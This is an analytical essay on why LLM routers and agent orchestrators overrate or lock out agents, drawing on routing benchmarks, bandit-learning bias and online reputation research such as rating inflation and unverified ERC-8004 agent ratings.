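For the first three kinds, the preference comes almost entirely from the average. The adjustment alone favours the expensive model about half the time. In a controlled test, adding random noise to the scores produced no preference for expensive models. Adding a small bonus for models with better average results made the score favour the expensive one 68% to 79% of the time, but this fell to about 50% when the researchers shuffled the same bonuses among the models. Routers also overused GPT-4 on the questions they had trained on, so difficulty with new questions cannot be the main cause.

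Routers and orchestrators give too much weight to a model's average performance in different ways. A router that predicts quality tends to pull each prediction towards the model's overall average. One that looks up similar questions does much the same when it averages over many of them. A router that learns from comparisons gets no information from ties, so it doesn't learn to prefer the cheaper model when both models do equally well. An orchestrator that keeps one overall score per agent is the extreme case, because it doesn't adjust for the subtask.

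This can happen even when the strong model's average is accurate, if the cheap model is underrated on easy questions. Ignoring the averages would not be a good solution, since they contain information about ability, and removing them often led to more wrong answers.

EquiRouter, the alternative that *When LLM Routers Overpay* proposes, takes price into account only when quality is about equal. During training, it compares models in pairs on each question. If one model did better by more than a set margin, that model should rank higher. If the two were within the margin, the cheaper one should. Each pair then adds a penalty:

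penalty = log(1 + e^−(score of the model that should rank higher − score of the other))

The penalty is 0.69 when the scores are equal. It falls to 0.13 when the right model's score is 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 when it is 2 points lower. EquiRouter takes a weighted average of these penalties and adds a separate penalty for errors in predicting quality. In use, it removes any model over the budget and picks the one with the highest score from the rest.

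On RouterBench, EquiRouter matched the accuracy of the strongest single model at 89% of the cost of always using that model. The best competing router needed 98% of that cost. Across all four test collections, EquiRouter's cost ranged from 78% to 95% of the strongest model's, though the costs in two of them were estimates based on model size. By contrast, a router trained to subtract a price penalty from quality on every question never reached the strongest model's accuracy.

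These savings are useful but modest, and little of them comes from the rule about price. Without that rule, the cost rose only from 89.1% to 89.3% on RouterBench, and by at most 1.5 percentage points on the other collections. When the researchers used 60% of RouterBench for training instead of 40%, two older routers beat EquiRouter on cost. The evidence about why routers overpay is therefore stronger than the evidence for this remedy. EquiRouter also learns from every model's result on each training question, results that an orchestrator with partial feedback does not have.

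The paper also tested Jev 1.14, a commercial decision model not trained specifically for routing. For each question, it received every candidate's results on 32 similar ones. With no spending limit and instructions to consider only quality and ignore cost, it chose a needlessly expensive model on 79% of RouterBench questions. This mainly confirms that a model overspends when it has no reason to save money.

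### Choosing partners on evidence

*Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, October 2026) tested something closer to an orchestrator's problem. In 324 scenarios with three decisions each, seven models decided whether to rely on imperfect partners, check their work, help them or use a substitute. Every scenario gives the costs and the odds, so Chu and Huang could calculate the best choice at each step.

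In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being good at a kind of job. A good partner succeeds 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. After the first job, a software change may alter the partner's ability. A partner that succeeded on the first job has a 73.5% chance of succeeding on the last, and one that failed has a 51% chance. A failure on the last job costs 12, so relying on the partner has an expected cost of 3.18 if the first job succeeded and 5.88 if it failed. A guaranteed substitute costs 3.50, so the model should rely on the partner only if the first job succeeded.

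The models differed widely:

| Model | All three decisions right | Paid a little more at first in order to learn | Bought an unnecessary test |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 15 of 15 | 0 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 12 of 15 | 26 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 9 of 15 | 5 of 32 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 12 of 15 | 13 of 32 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 1 of 15 | 29 of 32 |
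| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 0 of 15 | 21 of 32 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 3 of 15 | 14 of 32 |

The middle column covers scenarios in which the model learns too little from the cheapest first choice. In one of them, the model can reserve routes suggested by two advisers or rely on one adviser. Reserving both costs 0.02 less in the first round, but the model does not learn which adviser was right. Relying on one saves 0.60 over all three rounds. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 reserved both.

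Seven kinds of task came in two versions, one offering information through a separate audit and the other through the choice of assignment. Claude Sonnet 5 always bought a worthwhile audit but never chose the assignment that would have taught it the same sort of thing. Seven pairs is a small sample, but it suggests that developers may get more exploration from some models by presenting it as an explicit test of an agent.

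Some models were rightly more cautious after a partner failed than after it succeeded, but they were too cautious in both cases. In a scenario about contracts, the best response to a success was to keep the ordinary contract, and the best response to a failure was to pay more for one that rewarded performance. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 bought the performance contract after a success and an even more expensive guarantee after a failure.

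Better information about the partner did not reliably fix such errors. Chu and Huang repeated 24 scenarios, this time giving the models the exact probability that each partner was in a good or weak state. In comparable decisions, GPT-6 Luna corrected four mistakes and made three new ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 corrected six and made five new ones.

These scenarios are much simpler than an orchestrator's work. They last only three steps, and their rules state how likely partners are to succeed. An orchestrator has to estimate success rates from its own record, over many more subtasks and often with unreliable grades. Chu and Huang also ran each scenario only once per model, so they could not measure how much a model's choices vary between runs.

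The claim that orchestrators overrate particular agents is therefore partly an extrapolation. The evidence for greediness and frequency bias comes from bandit games with fairly small 2024 models. The studies of tools and simulated markets show that wording and order can decide a model's choice when it has no record of past results. The router experiments use past results, but most of their routers were trained on every model's answers. None of these experiments had a language model build up a record of several agents over a long series of subtasks and use it to assign new work. GPT-5.6 Sol's near-perfect decisions suggest that a strong model can avoid many of these errors when it knows the odds, but an orchestrator usually has to learn the odds from only the agents it chooses.

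## How routing decisions hide their own mistakes

An orchestrator that sees results only from the agents it chooses can detect when it has overrated an agent, but not when it has underrated one. An overrated agent gets more work, and honest grades on that work lower its score, whereas an underrated agent stops getting work and so produces no new results that could raise its score.

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sat on a hot stove lid once and would never again sit on one, even a cold one. They wanted to explain why people and organisations seem to avoid risk and change. Anyone who repeats what worked and drops what failed, even without disliking risk, will drop some good options by mistake, especially risky or new ones, which are more likely to look bad at first.

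### When overrating lasts

Sound grading exposes an overrated agent, but it takes longer when the agent has a long, flattering record. Suppose agent A has completed 9 of 10 subtasks although its true success rate is only 60%, while agent B's recorded and true success rates are both 80%. The orchestrator picks A. With average luck, A completes three of its next five subtasks, which brings its record to 12 of 15, level with B. If A's lucky record had been 90 of 100, it would need about 50 more subtasks to fall that far, and B would have completed about ten more of those 50 than A did.

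Now suppose A's score of 60% is accurate, but B has completed only 5 of 10 subtasks despite a true success rate of 80%. The orchestrator again picks A, and A's results keep confirming its score. Those results contain no information about B, so B's score stays at 50% indefinitely.

Giving A more tasks won't reveal that it is overrated if the grades are too generous, because its score then settles at its recorded success rate, not its true one. A grader that is equally lenient with every agent overrates them all but usually keeps them in the right order. If the grader is much easier on A's bad work than on B's, though, A can stay ahead no matter how many results come in. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar problem in systems that keep a library of skills and retire the ones that perform badly. Once the judge passes too many failures, extra samples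 can't make the retirements reliable.

Unreported failures inflate an agent's record, just as generous grades do. If users report all of A's successes but only a quarter of its failures, its record approaches 60 successes for every 10 failures, a recorded success rate of 86%.

A can also keep getting work even when its score is accurate, because the orchestrator underrates B, as in the second example. An audit of A alone would then find nothing wrong, and only new results from B would reveal the mistake.

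### Lock-out after a single trial

This can happen easily. In a simple example, agent A again succeeds on 60% of subtasks and agent B on 80%. The orchestrator tries each agent once, then always picks the one with the higher score, or A if they tie.

If B fails its first trial, it never gets another subtask. In 12% of runs, as in the earlier example, A succeeds and B fails, so their plain averages are 1 and 0. A's average can fall but never reach 0, because it includes a success, so A stays ahead of B. In another 8% of runs, both agents fail, and B is still excluded because ties go to A.

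A more careful chooser would not read so much into one trial. Suppose it starts by treating every success rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior) and uses the results to update its estimate. Its best estimate, called the posterior mean, has a simple formula:

score = (successes + 1) / (attempts + 2)

After A succeeds and B fails, A scores 2/3 and B scores 1/3. B gets another task only if A's score falls below 1/3, which happens when A has at least two more failures than twice its successes. With one success and no failures so far, A would need four straight failures to reach that point, and each further success adds two to the number of failures needed.

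Let r be the probability that A ever gets one step closer than it is now. With probability 0.4, A fails on the next subtask and is there at once. With probability 0.6, it succeeds and then has three steps to cover, which it eventually does with probability r³. So:

r = 0.4 + 0.6r³

The relevant solution is r ≈ 0.457. The probability of covering all four steps is r⁴, or about 4.4%. B therefore stays out in 95.6% of these cases, which is about 11.5% of all runs. This is a minimum, because the runs in which both agents fail their trials add about 4.3% more, and B can also drop out again after it returns. Each lock-out means 0.2 fewer successes per subtask, or about 200 fewer over a thousand subtasks. This loss could grow if agents also improve with practice.

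A score that gives less weight to old results lets the orchestrator return to B. With the moving average from the earlier example, A leads B by only 0.55 to 0.45 after the trials. Two failures in a row would lower A to about 0.446, and the orchestrator would try B again. Since A fails 40% of the time, this will happen eventually. But the orchestrator will also keep abandoning B after B's unlucky runs. Denrell and March found a similar trade-off, in which slower learning and less reliable memory make a learner less likely to reject good options hastily but more likely to stick with bad ones.

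Circumstances can also force a decision-maker to reconsider an option it has been avoiding. *Hot Stove Effect*, an overview of this research, points out that friends and bosses often get people to do things they would otherwise have avoided. Workload can have a similar effect on an orchestrator. In the system Qi and colleagues designed, a long queue lowers an agent's total score, so when the favourite agent is busy, subtasks could go to an underrated rival.

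Giving each agent two or ten initial trials would make lock-out less likely, but the risk falls slowly when the agents are close in ability. In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) studied choosers that always pick the option with the higher average. They proved that the probability of never using the better option again is at least some constant divided by √N, where N is the number of initial trials of each option. Quadrupling the trials halves this minimum risk. When the gap between the options is wide, the minimum falls much faster. Lock-out also matters less when the agents are close, because the worse agent does almost as well on each subtask. The same minimum applies to pessimistic choosers, which mark options down when they have few results, so an orchestrator that distrusts agents with short records faces the same minimum risk of lock-out.

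A little self-interested exploration doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose each user's session has its own orchestrator, which assigns several subtasks and shares its results with all later sessions. The orchestrator has some reason to explore, because what it discovers early in the session can help it later. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins, 2026) models this kind of situation with two options and a small penalty for each use. Even though every chooser in the model follows the best possible plan for its own session, choosers sometimes abandon the better option for good, so their total expected regret grows in proportion to the number of sessions. Each orchestrator explores only as much as benefits its own session, which is too little for all the sessions together.

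Wrongly dropping a good agent does less harm when the pool is large. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) reports that always picking the best-looking option can beat a standard exploration rule when there are many options. A chooser that keeps dropping agents after failures will try many of them, and it may settle on one that is nearly as good as the best, but only if the pool contains several good agents. If the pool has one excellent agent and many poor ones, a single bad trial of the excellent agent could still leave the chooser with a poor one.

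### Averages that are too low and a leader that looks too good

Lock-out is an extreme form of a more general bias. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that when past results influence who gets the next task, each option's average tends to be too low. Their proof assumes that an option never gets less work because its average is better, and that when the chooser passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which of the others it picks. Many common selection rules meet both conditions.

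The two-agent example shows where the bias comes from. Give A and B one trial each, then give a third subtask to the agent with the higher plain average, with ties again going to A. There are three possibilities for A:

| Result of the trials | Share of runs | A's expected average after the third subtask |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 60% | 0.8 |
| A fails, B succeeds | 32% | 0 |
| Both fail | 8% | 0.3 |

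After a lucky start, A gets another subtask, and its average falls from 100% towards its true rate. After an unlucky start, A often gets no more work, so its average stays at 0%. Over all runs, A's average is 50.4%, almost 10 percentage points below its true rate of 60%. The formula Nie and colleagues derived for this case gives B an average of 76.8%, about 3 points below its true rate of 80%.

The bias can arise even when an agent is only sampled less after poor results, rather than dropped completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which payoffs average zero and have a standard deviation of 1. A learner takes two samples, then takes ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is only 1/6, but if they average −1, it is −2/3, because one new sample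 offsets them less than ten do. Over all cases, the expected final average is −0.141.

Denrell proved that a moving average has the same bias. Bayesian learners, who weigh the evidence correctly and start with an accurate idea of how options vary, are right on average. But when promising options are sampled more, more than half of these learners can still end up with an estimate below the average for all options. The bias in plain averages fades if every agent keeps getting some work, but not if agents are locked out.

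This downward bias coexists with the optimizer's curse, which makes the leading agent's score too high on average. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019) explain in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* that the downward bias applies to an agent named in advance, while the upward bias applies to whichever agent is ahead.

Both appear in the same three subtasks. A's average is about 10 points too low and B's about 3 points too low. Yet after the third subtask, the leader's average is 0.888 while its true success rate averages 0.702, so it looks nearly 19 points better than it is. The low averages come largely from runs in which an agent failed early, and in most of those runs that agent isn't the leader.

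Shin and colleagues call the earlier result misleading for practitioners, who might conclude that an agent's record understates its ability. The warning is fair because the agent an orchestrator is about to use is usually the leader. They also show that stopping a test at a favourable moment inflates the score. If a developer tests A until its first success and then records its average, the recorded success rate will be about 77% on average, although A's true rate is 60%.

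### Routers that train on their own choices

Routers face the same problem if they learn from the results of models they chose earlier. Most research avoids it because, as Moslem and Kelleher (2026) note in *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference*, developers typically train routers with full feedback, which is expensive to collect. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a router retrained on its own past decisions could reinforce its misjudgments, and reports that none of the systems it reviewed addresses this.

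*RouterWorld* (Li, Emelin and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 routing methods more directly. The researchers ran seven openly available models, with 2 to 235 billion parameters, on about 48,000 questions and stored every answer. A language-model judge marked the answers right or wrong, and agreed with a panel of human experts on 92% of a sample. Because the researchers had every result, they could give a router only some of them and still calculate what it had missed.

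The experiments used two designs with partial feedback. In Cold-Start, a router trains once on a log in which a randomly chosen model answered each question. In Voyager, questions arrive in batches, and randomly chosen models answer the first batch. The router trains on those results and chooses models for the second batch, then trains on both batches before choosing for the third. The router's choices therefore affect what it learns next in Voyager, but not in Cold-Start.

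Li and colleagues measured both accuracy and a score that rewards speed. A wrong answer scores 0, and a right answer scores 1 if it came from the fastest model that answered correctly, or less if it came from a slower one. For example, if the router picks the third-fastest correct model and it takes four times as long as the fastest, the score is 0.125. The table compares full feedback with Cold-Start.

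| Router | Accuracy, full feedback | Accuracy, Cold-Start | Speed score, full feedback | Speed score, Cold-Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avenger (groups similar questions) | 45.9% | 89.1% | 0.371 | 0.149 |
| Looks up the nearest past questions | 52.3% | 71.8% | 0.397 | 0.222 |
| Small neural network | 52.0% | 83.6% | 0.430 | 0.216 |
| Fine-tuned language model (1.5 billion parameters) | 54.2% | 84.6% | 0.444 | 0.227 |
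| BaRP (learns from rewards and explores) | 76.6% | 88.6% | 0.298 | 0.157 |
| Always the largest model | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0.149 | 0.149 |

With partial feedback, Avenger ended up always choosing the largest model. The other routers also became more accurate and slower. Average accuracy across routers rose by 24.7 percentage points, while the average speed score fell by more than 0.16.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the user wants. Someone who cares only about right answers would prefer the collapsed Avenger, which was right almost twice as often as before. It could be a poor choice for a voice assistant, where a pause of several seconds spoils the conversation.

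The collapse came largely from a change in what the routers learned to do, not from the hot stove effect, since the random log gave every model a similar share of the questions. With full feedback, the researchers trained many of the routers to pick the fastest model that answered correctly. In Cold-Start, nobody could tell which model that was, so the researchers kept the questions that the logged model had answered correctly and treated that model as the right choice. The most accurate model therefore appeared most often as the right choice. Avenger ranked models by the speed score with full feedback but by accuracy alone in Cold-Start. The log recorded how long each answer took, so a different ranking rule might have preserved some of Avenger's speed.

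Voyager is the better test of whether routers hide their own mistakes. Most routers barely improved over five rounds, even though they had more data each round. BaRP improved noticeably, and its speed score rose from 0.294 to 0.320. Li and colleagues attribute this to exploration. BaRP makes rewarded choices more likely but keeps some randomness, while the other routers mostly learn to repeat past choices that turned out well.

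That explanation fits the theory, but the evidence for it is weak. The gain is small, and BaRP differs from the other routers in more than its exploration. Some exploration during training also does not guarantee a good final choice. In another partial-feedback test, on longer tasks such as online shopping and office work, BaRP always chose the least accurate of six models, which was right 23% of the time, while the most accurate was right 60% of the time.

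Always choosing one model is rational if that model is the best at everything that matters. Li and colleagues argue that this explains why several routers defaulted to the largest model in the longer tasks. A strong planner can finish in fewer steps, which makes up for being slower at each one. In simulated household tasks, the largest model typically needed 18 steps, while a 20-billion-parameter model needed 50.

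But their results show that the largest model was not best at everything. In a test with three models, always choosing the largest gave 68.0% accuracy. The best router with partial feedback reached 78.5% and also had a better speed score (0.658 against 0.497). So collapse lost this advantage in that test, even if no router could have detected the loss from one model's results alone.

In a further experiment, the researchers replaced the random log with logs of choices by more capable language models. Routers trained on these logs did better, but none had a higher speed score than the model whose choices it learned from. An orchestrator trained on an old one's decisions may therefore neglect the same agents.

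Routers can collapse even with full feedback. The routers in *When LLM Routers Overpay* were trained on every model's results and still overused GPT-4. Routers can also collapse onto a small model. Garg and Sagtani trained a router on data in which the smallest model was the right choice 79% of the time, and it sent nearly everything to that model. Its accuracy on MMLU was 54.1%, while the best possible routing among these models would have reached about 82.1%. Unlike Avenger's collapse, this one saved money but reduced accuracy.

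### Small errors in a long chain

Routing mistakes matter more when a job has many steps. Suppose a job has ten steps and all of them must succeed. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). At 90% per step, it succeeds about 35% of the time. An orchestrator that rates every agent at 95% when the true rate is 90% would therefore overestimate the job's chance of success by about 25 percentage points.

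This calculation assumes that steps succeed or fail independently, but often they don't, because a confusing request or a badly organised program makes every step harder. Suppose half of all jobs are easy, with a 99% success rate at each step, and half are hard, with 81%. The average is still 90% per step, but about 51% of jobs now succeed instead of 35%, because failures are concentrated in the hard jobs. Multiplying average success rates can therefore underestimate how many jobs succeed. It can also overestimate this if an agent's recorded rate comes from clean inputs and the previous agent gives it something correct but badly organised.

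Checking between steps can prevent many of these failures. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time, a check catches 80% of the failures, and the orchestrator retries each caught failure once. If retries also succeed 90% of the time, each step's success rate rises to 97.2% (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.9), and the whole job succeeds about 75% of the time. If the agent tends to repeat its mistakes and only half of the retries succeed, the whole job succeeds about 54% of the time. Sending the retry to a different agent may therefore help, and it also provides a result from an agent that might otherwise get no work.

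Intermediate checks also make it much easier to see which agent is at fault. Suppose a job has ten steps that must all succeed, each handled by an agent that succeeds 90% of the time. Replacing one of these agents with another that succeeds 95% of the time raises the job's success rate only from 34.9% to 36.8%. To tell the two agents apart reliably, the orchestrator would need about 9,600 jobs with each if it saw only the final results, but about 430 if it could grade that step separately. *Agentic Routing* (2026) recommends storing the results of intermediate checks so that a router can connect its choices to the final outcome.

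## What online marketplaces show about reputation errors

On an online marketplace, many buyers read and add to the same ratings, so one buyer's mistake becomes evidence for the next. An orchestrator is in the same position if it chooses agents by public ratings or shares its record with other orchestrators.

Suppose ten orchestrators choose between the agents from the earlier examples, A, which succeeds on 60% of subtasks, and B, which succeeds on 80%. If each orchestrator tries both agents once and keeps its own record, about two of the ten will see B fail and may lock it out. If only the first orchestrator tries both agents and the rest trust its record, there is a 20% chance that B fails its one trial and loses the work of all ten. Sharing records works much better when every orchestrator tries both agents before seeing the others' results, because they then have ten results per agent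 instead of one.

Hui, Klein and Stahl (2023), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, studied negative ratings that eBay buyers had left by mistake and that later disappeared from sellers' records. After such a rating, other buyers became more likely to rate the seller, and their ratings were more likely to be negative, even though the seller was no different. Hui and colleagues explain that a buyer with doubts about a seller learns more from a purchase and so has more to report. The mistake therefore changed which experiences buyers reported.

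*Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of research on ratings, distinguishes random noise, errors that shift the average, and errors that spread from one rating to the next. Collecting more ratings reduces the noise, but it can make the average less accurate if many of them are fake or come from unrepresentative buyers.

### Ratings that rise without better work

Filippas, Horton and Golden (2022), in *Reputation Inflation*, found that average ratings had risen over time in five online marketplaces. Using detailed records from one of them, where employers hire freelancers, they concluded that much of the rise there came from employers giving higher ratings without being more satisfied, which they call reputation inflation. The published abstract doesn't say how large this effect was, so the numbers below come from a 2020 draft of the paper.

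The share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating grew from 33% in the early data to 85% in 2016. Better freelancers or better matching could have caused this, so Filippas and colleagues compared the stars with the comments that employers wrote. They trained a program on early comments to predict how many stars each employer had given, then applied it to later ones. The average rating rose from 3.96 to 4.86 stars, but the average prediction rose only to 4.25. So:

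share of the rise due to lower standards = (4.86 − 4.25) / (4.86 − 3.96) ≈ 68%

This estimate assumes that employers' comments kept the same meaning. If the comments also became more flattering, lower standards explain even more of the rise. A simpler comparison also suggests that standards fell. Employers who called the work "terrible" gave it an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015.

For a time, the marketplace also asked employers privately whether they would hire the same freelancer again. About 15% answered "probably not" or "definitely not", but fewer than 4% publicly gave three stars or fewer. Of those who answered "definitely not", 28% publicly gave more than four stars. Over nine months, private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose slightly, so growing satisfaction is unlikely to explain the rise.

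In March 2015, the marketplace began publishing each freelancer's average private rating. It updated the average only after five new ratings, so freelancers could not tell who had given which rating. Private ratings soon rose about 0.13 points, on a ten-point scale, above what the written comments predicted. Filippas and colleagues conclude that many employers did not want to harm a freelancer's prospects, since they had little reason to fear retaliation. They acknowledge that freelancers may also have started asking for high ratings once the average was public.

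Their model describes an employer who has received bad work. The employer hides this when:

benefit of honesty ≤ c × (freelancer's pay after a good rating − pay after a bad one)

Here c is the share of the freelancer's loss that the employer feels, through guilt or complaints. Suppose half of freelancers succeed 80% of the time and half 20%, and success is worth 1. Employers see only the latest rating. If all employers rate honestly, a freelancer can expect 0.68 for the next job after a good rating and 0.32 after a bad one, a difference of 0.36. If nearly all employers give bad work good ratings, the freelancer can expect 0.50 after a good rating and still 0.32 after a bad one, so the difference falls to 0.18.

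In this version of the model, a bad rating does less damage as bad ratings become rarer, because good ratings lose their value. This does not quite match the verbal explanation from Filippas and colleagues, in which a bad rating does more damage as bad ratings become rarer. The model therefore explains why ratings end up too high better than it explains why the pressure to raise them would grow.

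Inflation makes it harder to tell agents apart. If users hide three-quarters of their bad experiences, agents with true success rates of 60% and 80% will have recorded rates of 90% and 95%.

This kind of inflation requires raters with social motives, so automated tests do not produce it. An orchestrator that keeps a private record can also avoid it, unless that record relies on ratings from people. Those ratings may still be less inflated for agents than for freelancers. Filippas and colleagues expect less inflation when people rate products, because a bad review feels less personal, and many users probably think of a software agent as a product.

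### Why newcomers get too few chances

Even honest ratings can't help an agent that nobody has tried. In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, Pallais (2013) measured the value of a first rating on oDesk, another freelance marketplace. Pallais advertised ten-hour data-entry jobs and randomly hired 952 of the 3,767 people who applied at $3 an hour or less. The other 2,815 were the comparison group.

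Workers who did the job received a public rating from one to five. Half of those hired could receive only a coarse evaluation, which added a comment that they had been a pleasure to work with. The other half could receive a detailed one, which also described their speed, accuracy, punctuality and attention to instructions. A university ethics committee allowed detailed comments only for workers who scored at least four.

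The table shows how workers did on oDesk in the next two months, not counting the experimental job.

| Workers | Found a job | Average earnings |
|---|---|---|
| New, not hired by Pallais | 12% | $10 |
| New, coarse evaluation | 30% | $27 |
| Experienced, not hired by Pallais | 55% | $121 |
| Experienced, coarse evaluation | 53% | $101 |
| Experienced, detailed evaluation | 69% | $187 |

One short job with a coarse evaluation more than doubled a newcomer's chance of finding work and nearly tripled average earnings. It made no clear difference to experienced workers, who already had ratings. Experienced workers did gain from detailed evaluations, but newcomers gained little more from these than from coarse ones.

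The benefit seems to have come from the evaluations, not from practice or from being hired. During the job, other employers could see that Pallais had hired these workers but not how well they had done, and were no more likely to hire them than workers in the comparison group. They became more likely to do so in the week after the evaluations appeared. Among workers who scored four or five, a comment that the worker had missed the deadline lowered average earnings by $35, while a comment that the worker had met it raised them by $24.

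Across all workers, an experimental job raised earnings by about $20 in two months, more than the $16.64 Pallais spent per worker. Yet employers had not been making this investment, because most of the return goes to others. An employer who hires a newcomer pays the wage, explains the work and risks a bad result. If the newcomer turns out to be good, they can ask for higher pay, and every other employer can see the rating. More than half of oDesk's employers only offered one job, so they had little use for what they learned about a worker.

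Suppose trying an unknown agent wastes $5 of work on average, with a one-in-five chance that the agent will save $1 on every later job. A buyer with ten more jobs can expect to save only $2 (0.2 × 10 × $1), so it will choose an agent it already knows. A hundred such buyers together could expect to save $200, but none of them has a reason to be the first to try the agent.

The newcomer problem does not depend on social motives, so it applies to orchestrators too. It is mildest for an orchestrator with a private record and plenty of future work, because it keeps the benefit of what it learns. With a thousand jobs ahead, it should pay for the $5 trial. An orchestrator that runs for one short session has the same weak incentive to try newcomers as an employer with one job.

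According to Pallais, the problem arose partly because wages on oDesk could not fall below zero, so newcomers could not pay employers to take a chance on them. The developer of a new agent could offer free trials or even pay others to try the agent. But checking its answers would still take time, and wrong answers can do damage.

### How small leads grow

Buyers may also treat popularity as a sign of quality. Suppose two equally good agents, A and B, start with one review each. Each new buyer chooses an agent with a probability equal to its share of the reviews, then reviews it. The first buyer is equally likely to choose either. If that buyer chooses A, A has two of the three reviews and a two-thirds chance of getting the next buyer.

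In this process, known as Pólya's urn, A's share of the work eventually settles down, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%. So there is a 20% chance that one of the two agents ends up with more than 90% of the work, even though they are equally good. This effect, called cumulative advantage, can start with a trivial difference such as reply speed, which strongly influenced the buyers in the Magentic Marketplace simulations.

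In a 2006 experiment, Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up an online music market where visitors could listen to 48 unfamiliar songs and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw no information about other people's choices. The rest were divided into eight groups and saw how often people in their own group had downloaded each song, with all counts starting at zero. When people could see the counts, the most popular songs took a larger share of the downloads, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs still rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well.

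Cumulative advantage can affect any orchestrator that treats frequent use as evidence of skill, even one without social motives. The number of reviews helps show how reliable an agent's average rating is, but it is weak evidence of whether the agent is good. An orchestrator can avoid most of the problem by comparing success rates and trying less-used agents.

### How quickly ratings can reveal quality

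Despite these problems, ratings can be very informative. Hui and colleagues built a model of eBay in which buyers are more willing to report good experiences than bad ones, and fitted it to records of new sellers and a survey of online shoppers. In their simulations, buyers could tell a high-quality seller from a low-quality one more than 95% of the time after 25 transactions, which produced about 17 ratings.

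This result depends on sellers being either good or bad. If the two types are far apart, 17 results are plenty. Suppose half of all agents succeed 90% of the time and half succeed 50% of the time, and an orchestrator sees 17 independent, correctly graded results from one agent. It can identify that agent's type about 98% of the time. If the success rates are 80% and 60%, it would be right only about 82% of the time and would need roughly 55 results to reach 95%.

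Buyers also have to interpret the ratings correctly, which includes allowing for bad experiences that people did not report. This is harder if rating standards change. On the freelance marketplace that Filippas and colleagues studied, the average rating rose by about half a star in 2007 alone, so an old four-star rating did not mean the same as a new one. The ratings must also come from real customers. On eBay, every rating is tied to a transaction, so faking one costs money.

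Finally, the seller has to complete 25 transactions. Pallais's results suggest that this may be the hardest condition for a newcomer, since only 12% of the new workers in the comparison group found a job within two months. Hui and colleagues cite a 2020 model by Vellodi of how the need to build an online reputation can keep new sellers out of a market. That model assumes that buyers rate every transaction. If they rate only 17 in 25, a newcomer needs about 47% more transactions to collect the same number of ratings.

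### Ratings with no evidence behind them

Markets for AI agents already have public ratings, but many of these ratings do not meet the conditions that make eBay's useful. ERC-8004, launched in January 2026, is a standard for listing and rating AI agents on blockchains, which are public records that no single company controls. Xiong, Li and colleagues collected all ERC-8004 listings and ratings on three blockchains up to mid-May 2026 for *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026). They found more than 170,000 registered agents, but only 3% to 15%, depending on the blockchain, had a valid description and listed a usable service.

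Almost anyone except an agent's owner can rate it, even without having used it. Reviewers may attach proof of payment or a task reference, but this is optional and the system does not check it. Xiong and colleagues also looked for groups of reviewers whose accounts had received their first money from the same source, which suggests that one person may control them all.

| Blockchain | Ratings | Ratings with no evidence of a payment or task | Reviewers flagged as linked | Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers |
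|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 3,058 | 98.7% | 73.5% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 29,444 | 100.0% | 59.2% | 77.9% |
| Base | 122,798 | 99.3% | 90.6% | 86.8% |

A real customer may leave a rating without attaching evidence. But on Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had sent any payment of the kind that agents there usually accept, and one reviewer rated a single agent 1,181 times. The test for linked reviewers could also flag independent people who withdrew money from the same exchange. That is less likely as a general explanation, because the largest groups of linked reviewers moved from agent to agent with the same scores and labels.

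The effect of these suspect ratings varied by blockchain. Among agents rated by both flagged and other reviewers, the flagged ratings raised the typical score by 11 points on Ethereum, lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, and barely changed it on Base. The bigger problem is that most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base have no trustworthy record.

The scores are also very cheap to change. Suppose an agent has n ratings with an average of m, and someone wants to raise the average to a target t by adding ratings of 100. The number needed, rounded up, is:

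n × (t − m) / (100 − t)

An agent with two ratings that average 85 needs one more rating, of 100, to reach 90. With 200 such ratings it would need 100 more ratings of 100, which would cost about 27 cents on Base. Most agents have few ratings, so the typical agent needs only one more, which costs between a quarter of a cent and six cents. The system also accepts numbers far outside the usual scale, so an attacker can shift an agent's average with a single rating, however many ratings the agent has. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings that averaged 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring its average to zero.

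ERC-8004's designers warn against using unfiltered averages of ratings and expect outside services to work out which reviewers to trust. Xiong and colleagues argue that such services do not yet exist in the form the designers intended. They recommend linking each rating to a real payment or task and limiting any one reviewer's influence. They did not test whether anyone had lost money through manipulated scores. Little money is at stake so far, since the median agent on Base had received only 70 cents.

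Fake reviews can mislead an orchestrator that uses public scores to fill gaps in its own record, especially for new agents, because it has the least data on them. An orchestrator that relies only on its own grades of its agents' work avoids this problem.

*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) proposes limiting how much money a false reputation can put at risk. In this system, participants extend trust to one another in fixed amounts. A buyer can pay a seller only through a chain of participants who trust each other, and the payment uses up trust along the chain. If the buyer is satisfied, that trust is restored, and the buyer also extends new trust to the seller equal to the payment. If the buyer is not satisfied, the used trust is permanently lost.

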